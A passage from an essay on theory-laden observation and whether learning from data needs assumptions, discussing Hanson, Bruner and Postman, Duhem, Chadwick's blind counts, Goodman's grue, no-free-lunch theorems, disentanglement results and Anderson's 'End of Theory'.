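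The two sides also argued about a discovery involving one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. In 1979 his team reported an electric current in the heart that they nicknamed the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher cited it as a case where data raised a question nobody had set out to ask. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues replied that many currents behave this way, and that this one seemed funny only because a 1975 model, which Noble co-developed, implied that it should reverse at certain voltages. The current did not reverse as the model implied, so the surprise depended on a theory of the heart even though the theory's prediction was wrong. Hubel and Wiesel's weeks of unsuccessful experiments with dots were similar.

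Yanai and Lercher later showed 171 students the same plot, which made attention less of an issue. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* (2021), they report that 42 of the 119 students who expected a positive correlation concluded that there was one, compared with 7 of the 52 who expected a negative correlation. Expectations seem to have affected what the students made of the plot. They may have seen it differently, or they may have seen the same thing and judged it differently.

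### What people see

Hanson wrote that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball". He asked his readers to imagine Tycho Brahe, who believes that the sun goes round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believes that the earth goes round the sun, watching the dawn from a hill. The same light reaches their eyes, but Hanson thought that Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily journey while Kepler sees the horizon rolling away beneath it. He denied that they first see the same thing and then interpret it differently.

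One objection to Hanson's claim is that nearly everyone now agrees with Kepler, yet the sun still looks as if it is climbing. Hanson could reply that by "seeing" he meant more than how things look. Seeing a box as a box, for example, partly means knowing that it has a back. This is true, but it makes his claim much less surprising, because the claim is then only that Tycho and Kepler know or believe different things about what is in front of them.

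The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman had already tested whether expectations affect how things look, or at least how people say they look. *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949) describes how they showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four were trick cards with the colours reversed, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping when the student had identified it correctly twice in a row.

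On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at a full second. Twenty-seven of the 28 students reported at least one trick card as an ordinary one by changing its colour or suit, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half of the students reported compromise colours for the red spades and clubs, such as purple, brown, or black in red light. Others became confused, including one who said, "I'll be damned if I know now whether it's red or what!"

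Students recognised trick cards faster once they had experience of them. They needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card was the first thing they saw, 230 after recognising one trick card, and 84 after seeing two or three. Practice on normal cards did not help, which suggests that the students were learning to expect odd cards and not just getting better at seeing brief flashes. Bruner and Postman admitted that their design did not fully separate the two.

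Kuhn used the cards as a model of how scientists meet anomalies, and he suggested that people working in different paradigms, meaning different traditions of theory and practice, may have different visual experiences of the same thing. The experiment doesn't support so large a conclusion, because the students nearly always got past their wrong expectation within a second, without anyone telling them that there were trick cards. There is also some doubt about whether they were resisting the odd cards, as Bruner and Postman thought. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It classes the outcome as mixed and quotes their view that the findings do not fit a resistance interpretation.

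In the 1980s the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland argued about whether people's beliefs can affect what they see. Fodor's main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that open outwards. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer. Fodor concluded in "Observation Reconsidered" (1984) that the visual system is unaffected by most of what a person believes. He accepted that it makes its own assumptions in turning patterns of light into objects, but argued that everybody's visual system makes the same ones, so scientists with rival theories can see the same thing alike.

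Churchland replied in 1988 that vision can change a good deal, since people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down are bewildered at first but get used to it after some days. He also argued that if all human beings share the same built-in assumptions, this gives them agreement but not neutrality, since the assumptions could be false. Fodor answered that adaptation to the lenses shows only that vision can recalibrate itself, as it must when children grow, and not that beliefs do the recalibrating. This seems right, because wearers know from the start that the lenses invert the world, and knowing this does not correct what they see.

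Churchland's point about neutrality also seems right, though, and the two points are compatible. If vision has built-in assumptions that nobody can change, then no observation is free of assumptions. But these assumptions don't make Tycho's evidence useless to Kepler, because that would require vision to vary with the theories on which the two men disagreed.

Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments that seemed to show beliefs, desires and moods altering what people see by the time Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed the literature in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). They found none of it compelling. One of their objections was that subjects often guess what the experimenter wants. In one well-known study, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. When other researchers told people that the backpack contained equipment for measuring their muscles,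 the effect disappeared.

Firestone and Scholl also pointed out that some effects appear in experiments where a real change in perception could not produce them. They called this the El Greco fallacy, after the theory that the painter El Greco made his figures tall and thin because a defect in his eyes stretched everything he saw. Such a defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. Another group had found that people who had just recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If the subjects really saw everything as darker, they should also have seen the patches as darker, and the effect should have vanished. It persisted, so recalling the unethical act probably changed what they said about the room rather than how dark it looked to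 them.

The remaining complaints were that studies confused seeing with judging or remembering, failed to control for simple differences between images, and ignored attention. Somebody who looks at a different part of a picture will see something different, but Firestone and Scholl did not count this as belief affecting vision. Some critics thought this unfair, and the psychologist Gary Lupyan objected that attention and memory are part of how perception works. The objection matters less here, because a theory that directs a scientist's attention affects her data whether or not psychologists call the effect perceptual.

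One could raise similar doubts about the playing cards. A student who glimpses a spade-shaped blur for a thirtieth of a second, and knows that spades are black, makes a sensible guess when he reports a black spade. "Purple" is also a sensible guess for a colour he hardly saw, so the experiment cannot easily distinguish an altered experience from a guess.

Judgement can mislead scientists as much as vision can. The physicist Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875. He lit them with a flash and drew the image that remained in his eye, and his drawings were symmetrical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when he turned to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular. He then went back to his drawings and found he had recorded some irregular splashes all along but dismissed them as accidents. His eyes had apparently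 worked well enough, but he had decided that the symmetrical splashes were the real ones, and photographs were enough to correct the mistake.

### The words of the report

Feyerabend thought that the meaning of an observation report depends on the theory of whoever makes it. His best-known example, in *Against Method* (1975), is an old argument that the earth doesn't move. A stone dropped from a height of fifty metres takes about three seconds to land, and in that time a turning earth would carry a tower in Italy about a kilometre to the east. So if the earth turned, a stone dropped from the tower should land far behind it. According to the argument, the earth is still because the stone falls straight down and lands at the foot of the tower.

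Aristotelians and Galileo could agree on where a stone dropped from a tower landed, but they disagreed about what "falls straight down" described. An Aristotelian took it to describe the stone's entire motion. Galileo argued that it describes only the stone's motion relative to the tower. In his view, the stone also shares the earth's motion, which observers don't notice because they share it too, just as people on a smoothly sailing ship don't notice the ship's motion. Feyerabend concluded that Galileo had changed what the observation meant, and that observers usually make such interpretations without knowing it.

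This example shows that a report can contain a theory that nobody has stated. It also shows that people can get around this by using a more cautious description that both sides accept, such as "the stone landed at the foot of the tower". The doctor can likewise say "red spots" instead of "measles". There may be no description free of all theory, and philosophers have mostly given up looking for one, but two people who disagree only need a description that does not depend on the point in dispute.

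The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier used the same test for the quality of a gas but interpreted the results through different theories. Priestley believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, while Lavoisier came to believe that they take up oxygen. In the test, which Priestley taught Lavoisier, one runs the gas into a tube of water, adds what Priestley called "nitrous air" (nitric oxide), and sees how far the water level changes. Priestley took the change to show how much phlogiston the gas contained. Lavoisier, after changing his mind, took it to show how much free oxygen there was. They still reported the same water levels, and they gave similar figures for how long mice survived and candles burned in closed jars.

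### The instrument

Duhem asked his readers to imagine watching a physicist in a laboratory with a battery, some copper wire wound in silk, and a small iron bar with a mirror attached. The physicist pushes a metal rod into some holes, the bar swings, and the mirror throws a moving spot of light onto a ruler. If a visitor asks what he is doing, he will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying the swings of an iron bar.

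To get from the spot of light to the resistance, the physicist has to assume that a current deflects a magnet, that the deflection depends on the size of the current in a known way, and that a law relates resistance to current and voltage. Duhem added that a physicist always works with two instruments at once, the glass and metal object on the bench and an idealised version for which he can do the calculations. When he corrects a reading, he uses theory to allow for the difference between them.

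Instruments seem to be the most pervasive of the four routes, since most scientific data now come from them. Feyerabend thought that science might not need human perception at all. He imagined equipment that measures a quantity, and argued that its readings would test a theory as well as human observations could. If so, scientists can often avoid the problems of human vision, but they then rely more heavily on theories of the equipment.

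The theories an instrument relies on need not be about the object under study. Duhem's physicist could measure the coil's resistance without any theory of why copper conducts better than iron. A botanist who photographs leaves relies on optics but not on a theory of leaves. So data from an instrument can be theory-laden even when the search of that data is hypothesis-free in the middle sense, meaning that no domain theory guides it.

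Some instruments involve a domain theory. The brain scanners used in psychology experiments pick up radio signals from protons in the body. Software uses these signals to estimate how much oxygen the blood contains in each place, and researchers then infer electrical activity in the nerve cells, on the grounds that blood near active cells carries more oxygen. That inference relies on a claim about how brains work. Someone who searches a thousand scans for patterns without a hypothesis has already accepted that claim.

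### Whether theory-laden evidence can count against the theory

If theory influences the evidence, the evidence may only ever confirm that theory. Kuhn, Hanson and Feyerabend all raised some version of this worry, which would be serious if it were generally true. For example, an astronomer who adjusted every reading until it agreed with her theory would never find evidence against it.

But the theory behind an instrument is often independent of the theory under test. Duhem noted that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer relies on physics but can be testing a claim about nerves. He thought physicists were worse off, because their instruments depend on the same body of theory that they are testing. This exaggerates the difficulty, since physics has many parts, and one can use optics to test a claim about heat.

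In *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking discusses small dark dots that appear in some blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. The dots could have been an effect of the microscope, but a fluorescence microscope, which uses light, showed them in the same places in the same platelets. The two instruments depend on quite different physics, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same false dots. Neither instrument depends on a theory of platelets.

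A measurement cannot always be independent of the theory it is used to test. Physicists use models derived from Einstein's general theory of relativity to extract gravitational waves, which are ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes, from detector noise and to work out what caused them. They also use the same signals to test the theory. In one check, they subtract the predicted signal and see whether what remains looks like ordinary noise. In another, they estimate the properties of the black holes separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and see whether the answers agree. Either check could fail, so assuming the theory at the start does not guarantee that it will pass. But a model that was wrong in a way that mimicked a slightly heavier black hole could presumably go undetected, so physicists also want evidence from other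 sources.

The physicist Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge are a simpler case. He planned the work on the assumption that electric charge comes in units of a single size, and he watched charged oil drops to measure that size. As the philosopher James Woodward has pointed out, Millikan's apparatus could still have given him charges with no common unit. The assumption influenced what he measured and how he described it, but it did not determine the values he got.

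In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge and Vienna had a dispute in which the theory-laden evidence was human testimony. Ernest Rutherford had reported in 1919 that fast particles from a radioactive source could knock protons out of nitrogen nuclei. According to the historian Rentetzi, Rutherford and James Chadwick later concluded that certain light elements, including silicon, do not break up in this way. Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch, at the Radium Institute in Vienna, reported that they do. Two of Rutherford's students argued that the Vienna group was mistaking long-range particles from the source itself for protons. So the two sides could not even agree on what the other had observed. In April 1927, Kirsch and Pettersson's *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln* still acknowledged considerable contradictions between the two laboratories' results.

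The Cambridge and Vienna laboratories both counted particles by eye. An observer sat in the dark and watched a screen coated with zinc sulphide, which gives a faint flash when a particle hits it. In December 1927 Chadwick visited Vienna and had Pettersson's assistants count the flashes, since his own count would only have added a Cambridge observer's word to the dispute. Without telling them, he switched between the normal arrangement and one in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both.

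Chadwick's check assumed that particles cannot cause flashes on a screen they cannot reach. Both laboratories accepted this, and it did not depend on Rutherford's theory of the nucleus or on Pettersson's. The check discredited the Vienna counts, but it did not show that Cambridge was right about silicon or that people there were immune to the same mistake. In an interview, *James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969), Chadwick said that it was very easy to imagine flashes, and that he had made the Cambridge observers count for one minute at a time with rests in between. He also said that he had doubted some of Rutherford's counts from before this routine existed, and that they had turned out to be wrong.

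The assistants in Vienna may really have seen flashes that were not there, or they may have been unsure and reported what they thought likely. Chadwick did not need to know which, because a blind check works in either case. Scientists can therefore correct for the effects of expectation without settling the dispute between Fodor and Churchland.

### When theory helps and when it does harm

Most philosophers of science now think that theory often makes data more useful. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich has listed several ways it does this. Geologists who send sound into the ground record only how long the echoes take to return. They need a model of the rock to convert these times into depths, because sound travels at different speeds in different materials. The depths are more theory-laden than the times, but they are more useful to somebody looking for oil or a fault line. Astronomers and physicists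 likewise subtract a model of the background noise from their measurements, and the result generally represents the world more accurately than the raw numbers.

Data can also remain useful after people abandon the theories that guided their collection. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to make predictions from them. Geophysicists now use the same records to study how the earth's day has lengthened. They can do this because they know enough about Babylonian practices to separate the eclipse observations from the astrology. The philosopher Nora Boyd argues that researchers should therefore publish the assumptions they made in collecting and processing their data, so that others can undo the processing and repeat it with different assumptions.

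Theory does harm when it prevents contrary evidence from appearing or from being counted. For example, on 16 April 1912 Millikan recorded a good run with an oil drop and wrote "Publish" beside it in his notebook. When he later worked out the charge, it did not fit his other results, and he wrote "Won't work". He published neither the result nor his reason for leaving it out. There may have been something wrong with the drop, but as far as anyone can tell from the notebook, he thought so because of this mismatch.

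The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls it dogmatism when values push research towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Her point applies equally well to theories. An assumption may guide research as long as it does not have this effect. Whether it does depends on the particular study, and one can often find out by asking what the data would have looked like if the assumption had been false.

One researcher wanted to record orgasms in female stumptail macaques, so he fitted the animals with transmitters that measured muscle contractions and heart rate. But he set the equipment to start recording when a male's heart rate rose. When the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd pointed out that the vast majority of these orgasms occur when females have sex with one another, he said he knew, but was interested only in the important ones. Even if his recordings were accurate, someone searching them without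 any hypothesis could not have found the orgasms the equipment had missed, and more recordings made the same way would not have helped.

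## Why no method learns from data without assumptions

The equipment on the macaques missed most of the relevant events. But even complete and accurate records would not have settled what to conclude, because any finite set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. Hume's argument that past cases prove nothing about the next one implies this. In the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists worked out more exact versions of his argument, which let us ask what kind of assumption a learner needs.

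### Green and grue

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to think that all copper does, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that all the men there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* uses these cases to introduce a puzzle that Goodman, an American philosopher, published in the 1950s. Both inferences go from one instance to a generalisation, so something other than their form must make the inference about copper better.

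Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what a method must assume beyond its data. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date, say 1 January 2050, and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. If a gemmologist has examined a thousand emeralds and all were green, then all thousand are also grue. If she concludes that all emeralds are green, she will expect an emerald first examined in 2050 to be green. If she concludes that all emeralds are grue, she will expect it to be blue. Her observations fit both conclusions equally well. No emerald has to change colour, since the grue hypothesis implies only that the emeralds still unexamined on that date are blue.

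The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected, roughly, that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before the date and are blue, or are not examined before the date and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", which would mean "examined before 2050 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen". Each language can define the other's words in the same way, so neither grammar nor logic gives a reason to prefer "green".

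People can sort stones into green and blue without looking at a calendar, which is a good reason for them to use "green" rather than "grue". But that reason comes from their eyesight, which a computer program lacks, and not from the thousand emeralds. Suppose someone gives a program the notebook as a table, along with the rule that whatever has always appeared in a column will go on appearing there. If the column records green or blue, the program predicts that the emerald in 2050 will be green. If the column records grue or bleen, the same program predicts that the emerald will be grue, and therefore blue.

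Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" to "grue" because they have used "green", and words that apply to the same things, in many more predictions. He called such words better "entrenched". This is probably a fair description of how people choose words, but it does not explain why entrenched words should keep working in predictions. Goodman thought nobody could provide that kind of justification for any inference, including a deductive one.

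### The ugly duckling

A similar problem affects the idea that some things are more alike than others. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. It implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if every predicate counts equally. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of a thing, such as "is yellow".

Suppose we describe ducklings as yellow or grey and as small or large, which gives four kinds. A predicate can be true or false of each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates, including one that is true of every duckling and one that is true of none. Any two kinds share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates, because a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of each of the other two. The table lists the shared predicates for two pairs.

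| Shared by yellow small and yellow large ducklings | Shared by yellow small and grey large ducklings |
|---|---|
| yellow | yellow and small, or grey and large |
| yellow or small | yellow or large |
| yellow or large | grey or small |
| yellow or grey | yellow or grey |

The ducklings in the left-hand column share four predicates, and so do those in the right-hand column, although most people would say that the first have a colour in common and the second have nothing in common. Each kind satisfies eight predicates. It shares four of them with any other kind, and the other kind lacks the remaining four. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), measures resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two things has. By this measure every pair scores 4/12, or one third. With *n* kinds instead of four,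 there are 2ⁿ predicates and any two kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, so the score is still one third.

We cannot solve this problem by throwing out contrived predicates such as "yellow and small, or grey and large" and counting only colour and size, because colour and size are no more basic here than green was in Goodman's puzzle. If we call the contrived predicate "matching", we can describe each duckling by whether it is yellow and whether it is matching. This gives the same information as colour and size, since a duckling that is yellow and matching must be small. Yet the yellow small duckling is least like the grey large one if we count colour and size, and least like the grey small one if we count colour and matching, because those two differ in both respects. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the grue emeralds and the ugly duckling.

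Some philosophers have tried to escape the result by arguing that only certain predicates correspond to genuine properties, but Blumson shows that this is difficult. Dropping the predicates that nothing satisfies changes none of the scores, because no two things shared those predicates. Keeping only the most specific ones, such as "yellow and small", gives every pair of kinds a score of zero. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed an intermediate rule that allows properties like "yellow and small" but not properties like "yellow or small". However, "yellow" is logically equivalent to "yellow, or both yellow and small", so the rule excludes far more than he intended, and Blumson shows that it leaves each thing with only one property.

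Blumson's preferred answer is that properties count towards resemblance according to their weight. Goodman thought that people set these weights by what they find important, while the philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Blumson does not try to settle this, but even if Lewis was right, a program cannot discover the right weights by counting predicates. It could learn them from further evidence, such as which ducklings grew up to be swans. But then it would have to generalise to ducklings it had not seen, and a further theorem limits how well it can do that.

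### The lamp with two switches

Suppose a lamp has two switches. It is dark when both are off and lit when only the left one or only the right one is on. Nobody has tried turning both on. The lamp could be lit or dark at each of the four settings, so it could behave in 2⁴ = 16 ways, two of which fit the observations. In one, the lamp is lit whenever at least one switch is on. In the other, it is lit whenever the switches are in different positions, as with many staircase lights. The two differ only at the setting nobody has tried. The data given to Popper's counter machine likewise left open what would follow two blues.

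Whether a learner predicts "lit" or "dark", it is right about one of the two remaining possibilities and wrong about the other. Any three observations leave two such possibilities, so a learner that is shown three settings of each of the sixteen possible lamps and asked about the fourth will be right about eight lamps. This holds for a sophisticated statistical method and for a rule that always predicts the opposite.

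The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, it implies that every learner is 50 per cent accurate on examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. More data does not change this. Suppose a lamp has ten switches, which give 1,024 settings, and somebody has tried 1,000 of them. The remaining 24 could turn out in 2²⁴ ways, nearly 17 million, and any particular untried setting lights the lamp in exactly half of them. Trying another setting reduces the number of unknown cases, but it gives no information about the rest unless one assumes that the results for different settings are related.

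Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gave another version in 2014 that does not use an average. They showed that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although a different learner does the same task perfectly. So no learner is best at every task, even if we don't treat all possible worlds alike.

Computer scientists use the term *inductive bias* for whatever makes a learning method choose one generalisation over others that fit the same data. An electrician who knows that the lamp hangs over a staircase will predict that it goes dark when both switches are on, and her bias comes from a theory of how people wire houses. A program that always chooses the rule with the fewest words also has a bias, but it doesn't come from a theory of lamps. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, because a learner without one could not choose between predicting lit and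 dark.

Some people have inferred from these theorems that no theory could justify using one learning algorithm over another. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes an answer by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. Mathematicians can prove that, with enough data, such an algorithm will probably do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. This justifies the algorithm relative to the chosen set. For example, if the set contains only the rules "lit if both switches are on" and "lit if at least one is on", then with enough observations of a staircase lamp the algorithm will choose the second, which is wrong about one setting in four. This is consistent with the proof, which does not imply that the set contains a good rule.

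### Factors that no quantity of data can separate

The learner in the lamp example is told which settings light the lamp. An unsupervised method gets no such answers, but many researchers hoped these methods could still recover the few independent factors that vary behind a complicated data set. Given a million computer-drawn pictures of discs that vary only in brightness and size, the method would return one number for brightness and another for size for each picture. This kind of representation is called *disentangled*.

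Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases. The idea is easiest to see when the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *b* be a disc's brightness and *s* its size, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that the two vary independently. If we plot each disc as a point, with *b* across and *s* up, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Rotating a round cloud leaves it looking the same. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces *b* and *s* with two new numbers:

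*u* = (*b* + *s*)/√2 and *v* = (*b* − *s*)/√2

A disc with a high *u* is bright and large, and a disc with a high *v* is bright and small. Like brightness and size, *u* and *v* follow the same bell curve and are independent of each other. The pictures could therefore come from a machine with one dial for brightness and another for size, or from a machine with one dial that makes discs brighter and larger and another that makes them brighter and smaller. Both machines would draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that returns *u* and *v* has failed, because changing only a disc's brightness changes both numbers, but nobody could tell this from the pictures. Since one can rotate the cloud by any angle, there are infinitely many such descriptions.

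The theorem also covers clouds that are not round. If brightness and size are spread evenly over a range, the points fill a square, and rotating the square visibly changes it. But one can instead stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the cloud, and then undo the stretching. The result fills the same square evenly, and both of the new numbers depend on both of the old ones. The theorem holds for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density.

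Even somebody with every picture the machine will ever draw cannot tell which dials it has. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where some quite simple methods get as close as possible to the right answer as the data grow without limit. Somebody with a lamp, for example, can in principle try every setting.

Some assumptions do make the problem solvable. In 1994 the mathematician Pierre Comon showed that one can recover independent signals from records that add them together in different proportions, provided the signals do not follow bell curves. This is how a program can separate two people talking at once, using recordings from two microphones. The program uses no theory of speech, but it relies on the assumption that sounds add together. Researchers have not proved anything as general for signals that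 combine in more complicated ways.

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. All six methods they used train a neural network to compress each picture into ten numbers and then redraw the picture from them. The methods differ in how they push the numbers to be independent. The researchers ran each method on seven sets of pictures, including cars, toys and simple shapes, with six settings and 50 random starting points per setting, which meant training more than 12,000 networks. Because they knew the true factors behind each set of pictures, they could score every network on six published measures of how well it had separated those factors.

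The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random starting point, so a lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers also could not reliably identify the good networks without using the true factors. They tried several scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a network reproduced its input pictures, and found no clear relation between these scores and how well the network had separated the factors.

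They also chose the best settings on one set of pictures and used them on another, which worked only slightly better than chance. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected network 59.3 per cent of the time, or 54.9 per cent if the measure of success also changed. With the same pictures and measure but a new starting point, the figure was 80.7 per cent.

These results do not follow from the theorem, because all six methods had inductive biases. Some of the networks scored well, but nobody could tell which ones without already knowing the answer. The pictures were simple and the researchers had fixed the six settings in advance, so other methods or settings might do better. Locatello and colleagues accepted that real data may have a structure that a suitable bias could exploit, and asked researchers to be explicit about the biases they use. That request also applies to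 work on sparse autoencoders, which are unsupervised too.

### A world that is not random

The main reply to these results is that they treat every possible world, or every equivalent description of a world, as equally worth considering. Someone who gave equal weight to all the ways a lamp might behave would learn nothing about what it will do next from any number of observations. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, because it assumes that the past is no guide to the future.

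Goldblum and colleagues develop this reply using *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating yeses and noes have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Most strings resemble the coin tosses. There are so few short programs that at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues proved their own no-free-lunch theorem to illustrate this. If the labels in a data set are random and the set is large enough, then almost certainly no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on it.

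Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in most of the real data sets they tested could be stored in much less space than random labels would need. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in collections of photographs and in various tables, then used the networks to compress the labels, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file.

They also found that neural networks have a bias towards simplicity that suits such data. They took tables of numbers on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and arranged each row as if it were the pixels of a picture. A type of network designed for photographs still learned from these tables, and its preference for compressible solutions was enough to prove that much of its success would carry over to new cases. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave far higher probabilities to number sequences that came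 from short formulas than to sequences that needed long ones. Language models with random settings also favoured simple sequences. These models had not yet learned from any data, so the preference must have come from how engineers build the networks.

A preference for simplicity does not even require faith that the world is simple. Goldblum and colleagues use a known result that limits how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on the examples from which someone learned it. With probability at least 1 − δ:

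error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples and *K* is roughly the length of the rule in bits. If a program finds a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples, then with 99 per cent confidence the rule's error rate on new cases will be at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the examples. If the rule takes 100,000 bits, which is enough to store a yes-or-no answer for every example, the margin is about 59 points and the guarantee is useless. The result would still be true in a random world, but it would be no use there because no short rule would fit. Finding a short rule that fits a lot of data is therefore evidence that the part of the world the data describe is orderly.

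The guarantee holds only if the examples come at random from the same source as the new cases, and if one chooses the language for measuring the length of rules before looking at the data. The emerald example fails the first condition, because everything in the gemmologist's notebook dates from before 2050 and the rules disagree only about stones first examined later. In most programming languages "green" is shorter to express than "grue", but it would be longer in a language with "grue" as a basic word. Switching languages adds at most a fixed amount to the length of any rule, namely the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for a rule millions of bits long, but it can easily change which of two short rules is shorter. The lamp example has the same difficulty, since "lit if at least one switch is on" and "lit if the switches are in different positions" are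 about equally simple, and a preference for simplicity doesn't clearly favour either.

It is also unclear how much of the order in these data sets comes from the world and how much from the people who made them. Someone recorded the airline and the departure time because they expected these to affect delays. A table pairing delays with the pilots' favourite colours would probably have been much harder to compress. So a general preference for simplicity may succeed partly because of the domain theories of the people who chose the columns.

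*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* makes a more philosophical objection. Whatever set of rules a learner favours, simple or not, there are possible situations in which none of them is any good. People believe that the world is orderly because it has been so far, which is the kind of inference from past to future that Hume doubted. This is correct, but it should not worry data-driven scientists in particular, since a biologist who relies on a detailed theory of cells also assumes that cells will go on behaving as they have.

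Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same idea to argue that neural networks are worth trying to understand. They equate structure with compressibility. A swinging pendulum has structure because an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce its whole path. Training data inherit structure from the world, and a network can handle new cases to the extent that it has learned this structure. They add that compression alone does not bring understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to follow. This limits how far the simplicity reply can solve Locatello's problem. The two sets of dials predict the pictures equally well, so success at prediction gives no reason to think that a network has found the factors a person would name.

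### Which assumptions a search can do without

All these results count against hypothesis-free discovery in the strong sense, as Popper's argument about repetition did, and they hold for every possible method. For example, if the program that sorted the photographs had given every predicate equal weight, then by Watanabe's theorem every pair of different prints would have been equally similar.

None of these theorems counts against the weak sense, since someone can use a learning algorithm without knowing which rule it will choose. They do not rule out the middle sense either, although people sometimes cite them as if they did. They show that a learner needs some inductive bias, but not that the bias must come from a theory of the object. People can prefer short rules, or assume that signals add together or that new cases come from the same source as old ones, without knowing anything about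 airlines or speech. Whether such general assumptions are enough depends on the subject. They were not enough for the lamp, where one has to either know about staircases or go and press both switches.

Pressing the switches is often the better remedy, but the discs require a different kind of data, not just more pictures. Locatello and colleagues suggest letting a method interact with what it studies, telling it which pictures belong together, or giving it pictures in the order they occurred. A film of somebody turning the brightness dial would show the discs getting brighter while their size stayed the same. But a method could learn from this only if it assumed that the factors behind a film tend to change one at a time. That assumption is reasonable for a machine with dials but wrong for films of children growing up, whose height and weight increase together.

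## The claim that large data sets make theory unnecessary

The theorems about learning leave open whether general assumptions, such as a preference for short rules, can replace a theory of the object under study. Chris Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of the technology magazine Wired, went much further in *The End of Theory*. He claimed that very large data sets had made hypotheses, models and the scientific method obsolete. People still cite his article in arguments about data-driven science, usually to disagree with it.

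### Anderson's argument

Anderson did not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. Google ranks web pages, translates between languages and matches advertisements to readers by statistics alone, without any theory of why people link, speak or buy as they do.
2. Scientists have needed theories because a correlation might be a coincidence. A model of the mechanism lets them connect two sets of data with confidence.
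3. Petabytes of data remove this need. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) At that scale "correlation is enough".
4. Theories are in trouble anyway. Physicists cannot afford the experiments that would test their latest ones, and the more biologists learn about genes, the further they get from a model that explains heredity.
5. So scientists can do as Google does, and let algorithms find patterns in data without any hypothesis.

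Anderson's best scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced all the DNA in samples of sea water and air instead of studying one organism at a time. According to Anderson, Venter discovered thousands of unknown species this way but could say almost nothing about them except that their sequences were unlike any others in the database. Anderson gave the same example in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, and named genetics as one of the best cases of correlation replacing theory.

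Anderson moved between claims of very different strength. Analysing data "without hypotheses about what it might show" is hypothesis-free in the weak sense, which is common. His slogan that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" suggests the strong sense, in which nobody even decides what counts as similar. Popper's argument about repetition rules that out. The claim worth discussing is an intermediate one, that scientists can learn a great deal about an object without any domain theory by applying general methods to enough data.

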